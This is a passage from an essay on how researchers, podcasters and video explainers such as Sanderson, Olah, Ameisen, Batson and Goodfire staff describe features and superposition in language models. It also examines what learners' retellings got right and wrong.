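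They tested the curve by changing the count within the six dimensions, which changed whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions made the model's predictions substantially worse only when the next token was a line break. The model has a similar curve for line width. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that their dot product is large when a certain number of characters remain. Combining the outputs of several heads with different offsets gives an estimate of how close the end of the line is.

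In the autoencoder they used, ten latents represent the count. Each responds to a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two are active at once. A single latent viewed alone would not look like a counter. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

The number of latents is a poor guide to the number of features, as a circle shows. Three latents at 120 degrees can reproduce any point on the circle exactly if two can be active at once. If only one can be active, ten evenly spaced latents leave an average of 3.2% of the squared length unexplained, and twenty leave 0.8%. Limiting how many latents can be active therefore favors splitting one circle into many pieces.

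### Is a circle still linear?

Engels and colleagues originally called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They later added "One-Dimensionally" before "Linear", after a discussion to which Olah contributed in his 2024 notes. He conceded that *Toy Models of Superposition* had confused the claim that each feature has one dimension with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thinks the second claim matters much more.

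A circle can still behave linearly in this way. The model can add a point in the circle's plane to any other active features, and it can scale that point without changing its angle. Each angle then works like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, so a probe for Monday needs only one direction. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, since each lies in a plane. They object only to the claim that every feature lies on a line.

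The reply preserves the parts of the theory that probes and steering depend on, but it makes features harder to count. Olah accepts that if every angle on a continuous circle is a feature, there are infinitely many features, and none is more basic than the rest. Calling the whole circle one feature avoids this, but researchers then have to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues found only a few groups they could interpret, and don't know whether other such groups are rare or their method missed them.

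A network can have features that do not fit even Olah's broader definition. Engels, Smith and Tegmark cite a study that found "onion-like" features, which do not lie in any linear subspace, in small recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks. Recurrent networks are an older type that reads its input one step at a time. Olah writes that it would be "back to the drawing board" if language models relied heavily on such features.

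## What the explanations have in common and where they differ

In most of the seven recordings, a feature is a direction, but the speakers differ in what else they tell a learner about it. Welch's second film is the exception and presents a feature as a position on a circle. The table's first row follows the paper that Nanda and Smith read on screen, and the row for Welch's first film relies on a viewer's notes.

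| Explainer | What a feature is | Sparsity | Cost of interference | Storage versus computation | Are features there before anyone looks? | Doubts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanda and Smith, 2022 | An entry in the toy network's input; elsewhere, a property that a large enough network would give its own neuron | Yes, as a probability | Yes, in the loss | Separate experiments | Yes in the toy model, unsettled elsewhere | The definition is slightly circular, and the neat shapes may not carry over |
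| Olah's lecture, 2023 | Perhaps a basic unit of computation | Yes, "the essential thing" | No amount | No distinction | He believes so | He has no compelling definition |
| Bricken and Douglas, 2024 | Four answers, including a direction and a hidden cause | Yes, but of data points | Mentioned, no amount | No distinction | Yes | Some data may form a continuous surface; features split |
| Sanderson, 2024 | A direction | No | "Some noise", no amount | Shows both, without contrasting them | Yes, by assumption | Single-fact neurons seem rare |
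| Olah with Fridman, 2024 | An idealised neuron, then a direction | Yes | No amount | Partly: weights set a separate limit | Yes, like stars | The linear hypothesis may be wrong |
| Welch Labs, 2024 | A concept with its own latent | In the autoencoder | No amount | No distinction | Yes | Superposition is a hypothesis |
| Welch Labs, 2025 | A position on a circle | Does not arise | Does not arise | Computation only | Yes, in one small network | He lists his own simplifications |

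Only the paper quantifies the damage that interference does. If a teacher doesn't explain how large that damage is, the rarity of features seems like a minor detail, and Sanderson could omit it without leaving an obvious gap in his lesson.

Outside the paper, Sanderson and Olah come closest to distinguishing storage from computation, but neither explains how much the limits on the two differ.

Olah's two explanations in the table differ most in the doubts he raises. Fridman's listeners heard that the linear representation hypothesis might be wrong, but they could hardly judge that doubt without knowing that the meaning of "feature" is also disputed.

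### Simplifications most of them share

The examples are mostly things people already have words for, such as Michael Jordan, Italy and birds, so a beginner can understand without mathematics what it would mean for a network to recognise a bird. But people choose the names, and they naturally show the clearest cases. Olah's team found high-low frequency detectors before anyone knew what they were for, and the latent for words that start with E except "elephant" has no natural name. A learner who has seen only tidy examples can't tell how many of an autoencoder's latents are as clear.

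When each concept has one direction, a teacher can explain three operations with a single arrow. A dot product reads the concept, adding the arrow inserts it, and lengthening the arrow strengthens it. If the weekdays are arranged in a circle, the first two operations still work, but lengthening the arrow for Monday doesn't mean more of Monday. Garg and colleagues also showed that a network can store a feature along one direction and read it along another, a possibility that the single arrow hides.

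When explainers describe finding features as undoing a compression or discovering stars, they assume that language models have a ready-made list of features, as the toy model does. This assumption makes the rest of the explanation easier to follow, because a reading of a feature can only be wrong if there is a correct value to compare it with. Without a list of true features, it is unclear what interference is. But learners rarely hear how much the features found by Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders differed, or that nobody has shown that language models meet the conditions under which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg proved that a unique list exists.

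Bricken, Olah in his interview with Fridman, and Welch in his first film all go on to discuss sparse autoencoders, and Sanderson recommends the term to anyone who wants to read further. The two earliest recordings came before the method's best-known results on language models. Sparse autoencoders help beginners by connecting a claim about geometry to something visible, such as a model changing its behaviour when a researcher turns up a latent.

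The ending also overstates the case for superposition. Olah called the interpretable features his team found a validation of the hypothesis. But Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that methods like the team's can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The autoencoder's success is expected if the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't rule out the alternatives.

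### Two explanations from Anthropic

Emmanuel Ameisen, who led one of Anthropic's papers on tracing how features influence one another, explained superposition on Latent Space in 2025. He first compares how many concepts vision and language models need to represent. If each curve detector covers a twelfth of a circle, a vision model needs only a few of them. A language model has to represent every colour, every hour of the day and the streets of every city, which is far more concepts than it has dimensions. Ameisen then arranges five directions in a plane "like the spokes of a wheel" and suggests that some might stand for red, chicken and the Declaration of Independence. A sparse autoencoder identifies which concept each direction stands for.

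All four simplifications appear within about three minutes. Sparsity comes up only as something researchers impose on the autoencoder, so a listener wouldn't learn that the five spokes work only if the concepts seldom occur together. Ameisen says the autoencoder expands the neurons into "the actual number of concepts that you think there are in the model". Ameisen is assuming there is a correct number, but also admitting that researchers have to guess it.

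He is more careful when he tells stories about using features than when he defines them. Anthropic once released a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature permanently turned up, and the model kept talking about the bridge. The team later realised that the feature represented something closer to awe at the bridge's beauty. One of the podcast's hosts had made a similar version of Google's Gemma by turning up several latents at once, including ones for place names and for the word "golden". A label can therefore fit a latent badly, and one concept can come from several latents.

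Unlike the earlier recordings, Ameisen also explains how superposition complicates shrinking a network by removing the parts that matter least on a set of examples. A neuron that looks unimportant on each example might contribute 5% to understanding English, 5% to doing integrals and 5% to breaking codes, so removing it could do more harm than expected. He also warns that autoencoders capture only part of what happens in a model and may never become perfect, however large they get.

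In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a lecture to a Stanford class, his colleague Joshua Batson covers much the same research but never uses the word "superposition". He shows a neuron that responds to computer code, Chinese, mathematics and the hemlock that killed Socrates, and says there was never any reason to expect neurons to make sense. He then borrows a guess from neuroscience, that a model uses only a few of its concepts at any moment. He calls this only a slightly better guess than hoping for interpretable neurons. His team tried it with a sparse autoencoder, and he reports that the resulting features are much easier to interpret than neurons.

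This argument for sparse autoencoders doesn't require a model to have more features than dimensions, or the resulting list of features to be the true one. Batson says he isn't claiming the features are "the right way to break apart the network", only that they are a way. He also says there is obviously no right answer to how many features there should be.

Batson describes a relative of the autoencoder that imitates the model's MLPs instead of just reconstructing one activation vector. On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", this method finds several features for Texas, including one for phrases like "everything's bigger in Texas" and another for the state's politics and courts. Batson's team groups such features by hand. When the team replaced the Texas group with features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento", and with features for the Byzantine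 Empire it answered "Constantinople". This is good evidence that the group affects the answer, but not that each feature in it is a natural unit.

In a medical example, the team suppressed a group by subtracting twice its normal strength. Batson says they often have to overcorrect like this, probably because other mechanisms in the model do the same job. A successful intervention may therefore push the model outside its usual range.

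Batson's most instructive example is a feature with no obvious name. It was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but also on a table of astronomical measurements and on journal citations. Batson didn't see at first that these involved the same kind of addition. In the table, observations lasted about 39 minutes, so one that began at a minute ending in 6 should end at a minute ending in 5. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, so the year the model had to predict was 59 + 36 = 95.

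Someone who saw only the texts would probably have called this feature polysemantic. But it seems to have a single meaning, which is a step in a calculation rather than a topic, much like the imagined direction for entropy. Examples like Italy and birds don't prepare a learner for a feature like this.

Batson estimates that the method reveals a non-trivial part of what the model is doing on about 40% of the prompts his team tries. The method doesn't try to explain attention, which he suspects often decides which of several strategies the model uses. Ameisen and Batson worked on the same team and drew on the same research, but Batson dropped the claim that features are waiting to be found and allowed that several features can make up one concept. His explanation lost little as a result, so these simplifications are a teacher's choice rather than a requirement of the subject.

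### Goodfire moves from lists to shapes

In August 2024, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam, founders of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and services, appeared on Nathan Labenz's AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. McGrath described an imaginary neuron that responds to both car wheels and cats' ears. He said that decoding neurons might be hopeless if they responded to everything, but that responding to two, three or four things suggests a manageable amount of structure. In his account, the breakthrough was finding the courage to train a very wide autoencoder, and "it just worked". Olah told Fridman the same story three months later, in almost the same words.

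Eric Ho, the chief executive, gave the most confident account. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he listed "mostly resolving superposition" among the field's achievements and said that researchers could reliably unscramble the neurons of arbitrarily large networks. His explanation has two familiar problems. He introduces superposition as each neuron encoding several concepts, which is polysemanticity, and, like Bricken, he attributes it to squeezing the internet into relatively few parameters. Partway through, he corrects himself and says that each layer has to encode more concepts than it has dimensions.

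His colleagues sounded less certain on The Cognitive Revolution in 2025. Balsam compared a sparse autoencoder to a window that shows only part of a model, and said "we are under no illusions that we've cracked interpretability". McGrath doubted that they could usefully spend a million dollars training a single interpretability model. He also noted that a sparse autoencoder builds in the strong assumption that features are literally directions.

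McGrath distinguishes two possible errors in describing a model. The autoencoder may misrepresent the model, and researchers may mislabel a latent. Either error could explain why turning up a latent has an unexpected effect. The distinction helps explain the Golden Gate feature, which influenced Claude as expected but had a slightly wrong name. It also makes failure harder to interpret, because a defender of the method can always blame the label. As a remedy, McGrath suggests checking whether a latent takes part in computations that make sense, as well as which texts activate it.

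By March 2026, the company's account had changed. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), McGrath asks listeners to imagine a model that represents numbers along a helix. A latent points at one place on the curve, so it might respond most strongly to 5, less to 4 and 6, and weakly to 3. Researchers can do a lot with such latents, but he says they really want the helix. A full explanation of how a model adds should cover every pair of numbers it can add, not just 17 and 54.

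McGrath also gives a practical reason. Someone who wants to change how a model handles the days of the week shouldn't have to correct Monday and then wait for Tuesday to appear in the training data. He tells The Cognitive Revolution that describing the days as seven unrelated things would be perfectly legitimate, but he objects that this leaves their arrangement unexplained.

Balsam gave a more general version later in 2026. According to the notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he thinks the linear representation hypothesis should be extended rather than abandoned. He defends the claim that a linear reading can recover features, but rejects the picture of a model as a bag of perpendicular concepts, each with a strength. Superposition never required perpendicular concepts, so he is correcting something closer to a popular simplification than to the hypothesis in *Toy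 Models of Superposition*. He also gives up some of what Olah said about strength.

Balsam's best example concerns steering. To turn Monday into Friday, researchers usually add the difference between the two vectors. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, adding half the difference gives a point only 0.22 from the centre, at an angle between Saturday and Sunday. He argues that points like this are unlike anything the model normally produces, which is why steering often does nothing at low strength and produces gibberish at high strength. Moving around the circle avoids the centre. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* shows this kind of steering moving a car smoothly up and down a hill.

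For weekdays, however, the curved route crosses the gaps that Gupta and colleagues found between the days, so part of it also passes through internal states that the model doesn't normally produce. Steering along a curve makes most sense for quantities that are continuous.

Balsam's proposed tool, the block-sparse featurizer, changes the autoencoder as little as possible. It still allows only a few features to be active at a time, but represents each one with a short list of numbers instead of a single strength. A single rabbit feature can then represent the ears and the face with different values of those numbers. The tool drops the assumption that each concept has one direction, but still assumes that a model's activity at any moment divides into a few separate parts.

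One of Goodfire's newer results involves a single neuron rather than a shape. Some models say yes when asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive because everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced this answer to a neuron whose activity rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning it up corrected the answer without causing other changes. The simplest picture, a single neuron with a meaningful strength, seems to have been the useful one in this case.

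Goodfire has a commercial interest in these explanations. It raised $7 million in 2024 and $150 million in early 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and it now sells an AI research agent for $1,000 a month. Labenz, who conducted the friendly interviews, disclosed that he had made a very small investment in the company. McGrath said that a lot depends on how far interpretability can succeed, "not least Goodfire". The company benefits if people believe that models have readable structure, whether directions or curves, and also if they think the free, older tools aren't enough.

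Some of the evidence for curved features comes from outside Goodfire, including Engels and colleagues' circles and Gurnee and colleagues' character-counting curve. But Goodfire has published much of the newer work, and its *neural geometry* (2026) includes Feucht and colleagues' account of how Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers. The people also overlap. Nick Cammarata, whose video inspired Nanda's walkthroughs, now works at Goodfire, and the notes for Balsam's latest interview list Olah as an adviser. Explainers may agree partly because they learned the subject from one another.

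### Linear features as an approximation

The November 2026 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues defines a feature more broadly than any of the recordings do. It describes a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses that concept. Directions, circles and helices all qualify. The causal requirement resembles Bricken's second answer to Patel and excludes patterns that researchers can read but the model never uses.

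A definition that allows features of any shape is little help in deciding where to look for them. Barez, Wu and colleagues are also not quite consistent about whether humans must be able to describe a feature. They say that a concept need not have a natural human description, but when they introduce features they tie them to concepts that humans can interpret. Under the narrower wording, it isn't clear whether Batson's feature for 6 + 9 would have counted before he worked out what it did.

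The review distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the strong version, directions are the best way to represent every concept, and an activation vector is approximately a sum of them. In the weak version, this holds only for some concepts. Results from probes, steering and sparse autoencoders support the weak version, while circles and other nonlinear representations are evidence against the strong one. The review therefore treats the hypothesis as "a useful approximation that holds in some settings". Most of the recordings imply a stronger claim, but this one still justifies teaching directions first.

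A direction that affects a model's behavior may also be only part of how the model represents a concept. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but according to the review, the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms. Calling it "the refusal direction" would then be misleading, even though it does affect refusal.

Barez, Wu and colleagues treat superposition more cautiously than any of the popular accounts do. They call it a hypothesis, not an established fact, in large language models, and they cite experiments in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature. They also argue that superposition isn't inevitable, because it depends partly on how people build models. Designers can limit how many neurons or connections a network uses at once, which may produce features that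 are easier to separate.

Even the review's explanation of superposition, like some popular ones, describes many nearly perpendicular directions without mentioning that only a few features can be active together. As in Ameisen's interview, sparsity comes up only in the discussion of autoencoders. The review also describes autoencoders as extracting "monosemantic features", although it warns elsewhere that many of the features may be illusory or have no causal role. Its practical advice is clearer. It recommends sparse autoencoders for exploring what a model might represent, and simpler supervised tools, such as linear probes, when researchers already know which concept they want to find.

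## What newcomers took from the explanations

Public view counts show that Sanderson has a very large audience, but not how many of those people have heard him explain superposition. His channel, 3Blue1Brown, had over 6 million subscribers in April 2024, according to *11th April 2024* (2024), an entry in Simon Willison's link blog. Awesome Papers' *Top videos*, a ranked list of talks and lessons about language models, last checked these counts on or after 9 August 2026:

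| 3Blue1Brown video | Published | Views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformers, the tech behind LLMs (chapter 5) | April 2024 | 11 million |
| Attention in transformers, step-by-step (chapter 6) | April 2024 | 4.4 million |
| Large Language Models explained briefly | November 2024 | 7.1 million |

The lesson on stored facts, chapter 7 of the same course, isn't on the list. Many people may still have watched it, because the ranking also depends on how strongly viewers responded, and the list includes a video with only 93,000 views. But its audience may be smaller than chapter 5's, since chapter 6 came out in the same month as chapter 5 and has 40% of its views. Viewers of chapter 7 also have to watch for more than 17 minutes before superposition comes up. It is even harder to tell how many podcast listeners heard Olah's explanation, which comes near the end of an interview of over five hours.

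Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, also includes the lesson and names superposition among its topics. Durham University's *Generative AI* page recommends a different Sanderson video, his eight-minute introduction to language models. Neither page shows how many students watched the videos.

### Six retellings

What learners wrote afterwards is better evidence. Six retellings, all apparently from 2024 or later, show which parts of the explanation people kept.

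Two of them seem to come from Sanderson's film. The notes in *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma* link to the moment when he discusses nearly perpendicular vectors. *I want to give you headache*, a beginner's post about GPT-2, names no source, but its main sentence follows his narration almost word for word.

Three others start from research papers. Sorensen published the hand-worked examples in September 2024. *Demonstrating Superposition* describes rebuilding the toy model in C as a "remedial exercise". Bolu (2024) explained the idea at an online conference in *Superposition in LLM Feature Representations*. The last retelling, Işık's Stanford slides from April 2026, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, combines a Michael Jordan example with material from papers.

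| Retelling | Starts from | Says that features must be sparse | Credits the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma | Treats features as a fixed list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma* | Film | No | Yes | Unclear, mentions only "storing ideas" |
| *I want to give you headache* | Probably the film | No | Yes | Yes, 662,000 "ideas" |
| Sorensen | Paper | Yes | No | Yes in the examples, less so for real data |
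| *Demonstrating Superposition* | Paper | Yes | No | Yes, the toy model's inputs |
| Bolu | Papers | Yes | No | Yes, but finds the definition "kind of circular" |
| Işık | Papers, perhaps the film | Yes | No | Yes, as yes-or-no questions |

Four of the six retellings say that features must be sparse, and the other two credit the lemma instead. If mentioning sparsity and crediting the lemma were unrelated, the chance of no overlap would be one in fifteen. However, this is a small sample found by searching, not drawn at random, and people who publish their notes are probably unusual learners. The two retellings that omit sparsity are also by far the shortest, so their writers may have known more than they wrote down.

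### What the film's viewers wrote

*Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma* correctly states the lemma as a result about preserving distances between points. It also says that the number of vectors that fit in a space grows exponentially, but doesn't explain how this follows from the lemma. It then repeats the film's claim about angles between 89 and 91 degrees and the faulty program, without the correction.

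In the other post, the author wrongly calculates that a model with 768 numbers per vector can store 662,000 ideas. That figure is e raised to the power 768 × 0.01745, where 0.01745 is the dot product of two vectors 89 degrees apart. The exponent should contain the square of the dot product, which is 57 times smaller. By the Welch bound, at most 1,002 vectors can all be within one degree of perpendicular in a space of that size. The author seems to have combined the angle and the word "exponentially" from the film, and got a result at least 660 times too large.

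The author then asks why anyone needs to scale GPT-2 up to hundreds of billions of parameters if the small model already has so much room. The film presents the same geometry as a possible reason why larger models work better, but a viewer who takes the number of directions seriously can conclude that larger models are unnecessary.

### What the papers' readers wrote

The people who worked from papers understood interference better, though they made mistakes of their own.

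Bolu uses the toy model's pentagon to explain why sparsity matters. If the input is a yellow square, the directions for "yellow" and "square" can add up to something that looks like "circle". This happens, for example, when the two directions are 144 degrees apart and "circle" lies halfway between them. The readings are 0.19 for yellow, 0.19 for square and 0.62 for circle. A bias of −0.31, followed by a ReLU, removes both correct readings and leaves only the false one. None of the seven recordings gives a beginner as vivid an example of what goes wrong when too many features are active.

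Bolu is less reliable on the need for superposition. Features in one activation vector share only that vector's dimensions, 768 in the smallest GPT-2, but the talk compares the number of features in language with the couple of hundred thousand neurons in all of GPT-2. Bolu also treats it as "proof" of compression that a sparse autoencoder extracted over 100,000 reasonable features from a layer with 512 neurons. The later experiments showed that the number of latents depends partly on how many researchers ask for.

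Sorensen's post gives the bias the wrong sign. It adds 0.5 to both outputs to offset the interference between two features that point in opposite directions, since 0.5 is the average of a random number between 0 and 1. But sparse features are usually off. If each is active on a tenth of inputs, both are off on 81% of them, and the network would then wrongly output 0.5 for each. The post also says superposition doesn't require a ReLU, although it did in the original experiment.

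*Demonstrating Superposition* reports a result that short explanations leave out. With 32 features of decreasing importance in two dimensions, the network settled on a hexagon that included the eighth feature but not the more important sixth or seventh. The paper concludes that training can get stuck in a worse arrangement, as Elhage and colleagues had also found. But its program omits part of the calculation used to update the network. It counts how moving a feature's arrow changes the reading of that feature, but not how it changes the false readings of the others. This omission may partly explain the odd hexagon.

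### Michael Jordan at Stanford

Işık presents an example like Sanderson's as a series of questions. Given the vector for "Michael Jordan", one neuron corresponds to the question of whether "Michael" is present, another to whether "Jordan" is, and a third to whether "Michael Jordan" is. All three answers are yes, and the next matrix uses them to add "plays basketball". The slides then introduce superposition with the question, "What if you cannot ask so many questions???"

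Işık takes the example further than the film does by using the shortage of neurons as the reason to share them. The slides then define sparsity as a probability and compare networks with and without a ReLU. They also cover an experiment from *Toy Models of Superposition* in which six features form three pairs. The features in each pair are always active together, but their strengths are independent. When the features are sparse, the network stores them in superposition. As they become denser, it behaves more like principal component analysis, an older method that keeps the directions along which data vary most.

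The slides end with the difference between representing features linearly and being able to read them linearly, which Garg and colleagues had made precise. A student in this class would therefore have come across both that difference and sparsity, which Sanderson's film leaves out. Somebody still has to know which features to ask about in the yes-or-no questions.

### Yoder's article on Hacker News

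Nick Yoder, the viewer whose estimates appear in Sanderson's written lesson, also wrote an article on how GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions can hold millions of concepts. According to *Mathematical Foundations of High-Dimensional Concept Representation in Language Models*, a summary of the article, Yoder's answer relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The article grew out of the flaw in the film's program. After Yoder reported the flaw, Sanderson invited him to share his findings with the channel's audience.

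In September 2025, a user called lawrenceyan posted the article to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Eleven hours later, the thread, *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*, had 286 points and 94 comments, many of them critical.

The most detailed criticism came from a user called cgadski, who pointed out that mathematicians already study this problem under the name "spherical codes", which the article never mentions. The objection is fair, but the literature might not have helped Yoder much. Another commenter searched for it and found mostly results for fewer than 32 dimensions. In a survey from the same month, Luisto also notes that published examples of good codes tend to stop at about 32 dimensions, far fewer than language models use.

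The same user, cgadski, also questioned Yoder's measurements. The labels on a graph were inconsistent, so it was unclear whether a constant that Yoder used for very large spaces came from 30,000 vectors in two dimensions or two vectors in 30,000 dimensions. cgadski wrote that in the second case, Yoder had extrapolated from two vectors to 10²⁰⁰.

Other commenters made these objections:

- The ReLU in the article's loss function did nothing, because its inputs were never negative.
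- Keeping unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular is the easy part. A model also has to preserve which related concepts are closer to each other, and small errors can change that order. For this reason, one commenter found Yoder's conclusion that 1,000 to 20,000 dimensions are more than adequate for human knowledge far too optimistic.
- Models don't need a separate direction for every concept. An "evil scientist" can be a combination of "evil" and "scientist".
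- The lemma preserves distances between a finite number of points. It doesn't guarantee that a continuous surface keeps its shape.

The point about the evil scientist applies equally to Olah's argument about Italy, and the point about surfaces is an early version of the problem with circles and curves. Several people also complained that the article read as if a chatbot had written it.

None of the main objections concerned how many features can be active at once. The discussion came closest when cgadski explained why exponential growth shouldn't be surprising. Sending d numbers over a noisy line conveys information proportional to d, which is enough to pick one symbol from an alphabet whose size grows exponentially with d. But picking one symbol corresponds to having a single active feature. Identifying one feature out of a billion takes about 30 bits, while identifying 100 takes about 2,500.

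Without that distinction, commenters proposed very large numbers. One suggested that 12,000 dimensions could hold 12,000 factorial concepts, another replied with 3 to the power 12,000, and the first then settled on 2 to the power 12,000. The word "superposition" led to a different misunderstanding. One participant had repeatedly heard that language models are quantum "because superposition". The conference page for Bolu's talk has an invitation to "dive into the quantum realm of LLMs", although the talk has nothing to do with quantum mechanics.

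### Experiments on learning from videos

No published study seems to have tested what people learn from any of the seven recordings. Controlled experiments on other subjects give some reason to doubt that a clear video is enough.

Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008), in *Saying the Wrong Thing*, randomly assigned 364 first-year physics students to one of four videos on Newton's first two laws of motion. The first was a concise lecture, and the second added interesting extra material to it. The third also stated common misconceptions and refuted them, while the fourth presented the misconceptions in a conversation between a student and a tutor. Students took a test before and after watching. Compared with the concise lecture, the refutation improved results by 0.79 standard deviations and the conversation by 0.83. A correct explanation was therefore much less effective when it didn't address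 what students already believed.

For *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues showed students a short video in which an instructor explained a scientific concept. In one version she spoke fluently and looked at the camera, and in the other she read haltingly from notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember about twice as much as those who saw the halting one, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they remembered.

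Repeatedly watching a practical skill can have a similar effect. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) report six experiments with 2,225 participants in total. The more often people watched somebody perform a skill, the more confident they became that they could do it themselves, but their performance at throwing darts, moonwalking and playing an online game did not improve.

None of this research concerns superposition or neural networks, and learning to moonwalk is very different from learning linear algebra. Newcomers also have fewer everyday beliefs about activation vectors than about moving objects. Still, many probably expect each neuron to represent one concept, and Sanderson corrects this only after building an example of such a neuron. The physics experiment suggests that presenting this idea as a common misconception from the start would help. Researchers could test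 this by showing newcomers different versions of the lesson and asking them what happens when a hundred features are active together.

### Did the picture come from the papers?

Some of what learners believe could have come directly from research papers, since four of the six retellings draw on them. On Hacker News, a critic of Anthropic's research posts complained that people "first learn about mech interp from these blog posts" and then copy the posts' loose language, including the use of "feature" without a concrete definition.

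Even use of the lemma doesn't reliably show Sanderson's influence. *Toy Models of Superposition* mentions it briefly, and a commenter on Yoder's article said that the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith had pointed out its relevance more than a decade earlier. Guha, who cites papers for superposition, also uses the lemma to explain it, and introduces superposition without saying that features must rarely be active together. Guha then argues that because researchers extracted millions of features from a much smaller space, those features must be nearly perpendicular. But a large autoencoder can learn many latents with similar directions, as in Bricken's example of ravens, eagles and sparrows.

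The Michael Jordan example has more than one possible source too. Google DeepMind researchers used it in their study of stored facts eight months before Sanderson's lesson, and the Stanford slides give no source for it. Other teachers have introduced the subject without Sanderson's video. In *Factual Association*, Kowshik and Feucht (2024) ask how a model completes "Coltrane plays the ___" and draw their answer from research papers, the earliest a 1973 paper on storing pairs of vectors in a matrix.

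The strongest evidence of the film's influence is that learners copied its details, such as the faulty program. *Morning Coffee* also offers direct testimony that its author began testing how perpendicular random vectors are after watching one of Sanderson's videos. That video presented concepts as directions that can be added, as in "ruler" plus "female" giving "queen".

The belief that features form a fixed list is much harder to trace, because it appears both among people who started from the film and among those who started from papers. The papers give good reason for it, since the toy model begins with a list of features, and anyone who rebuilds it has to write that list before training the network.
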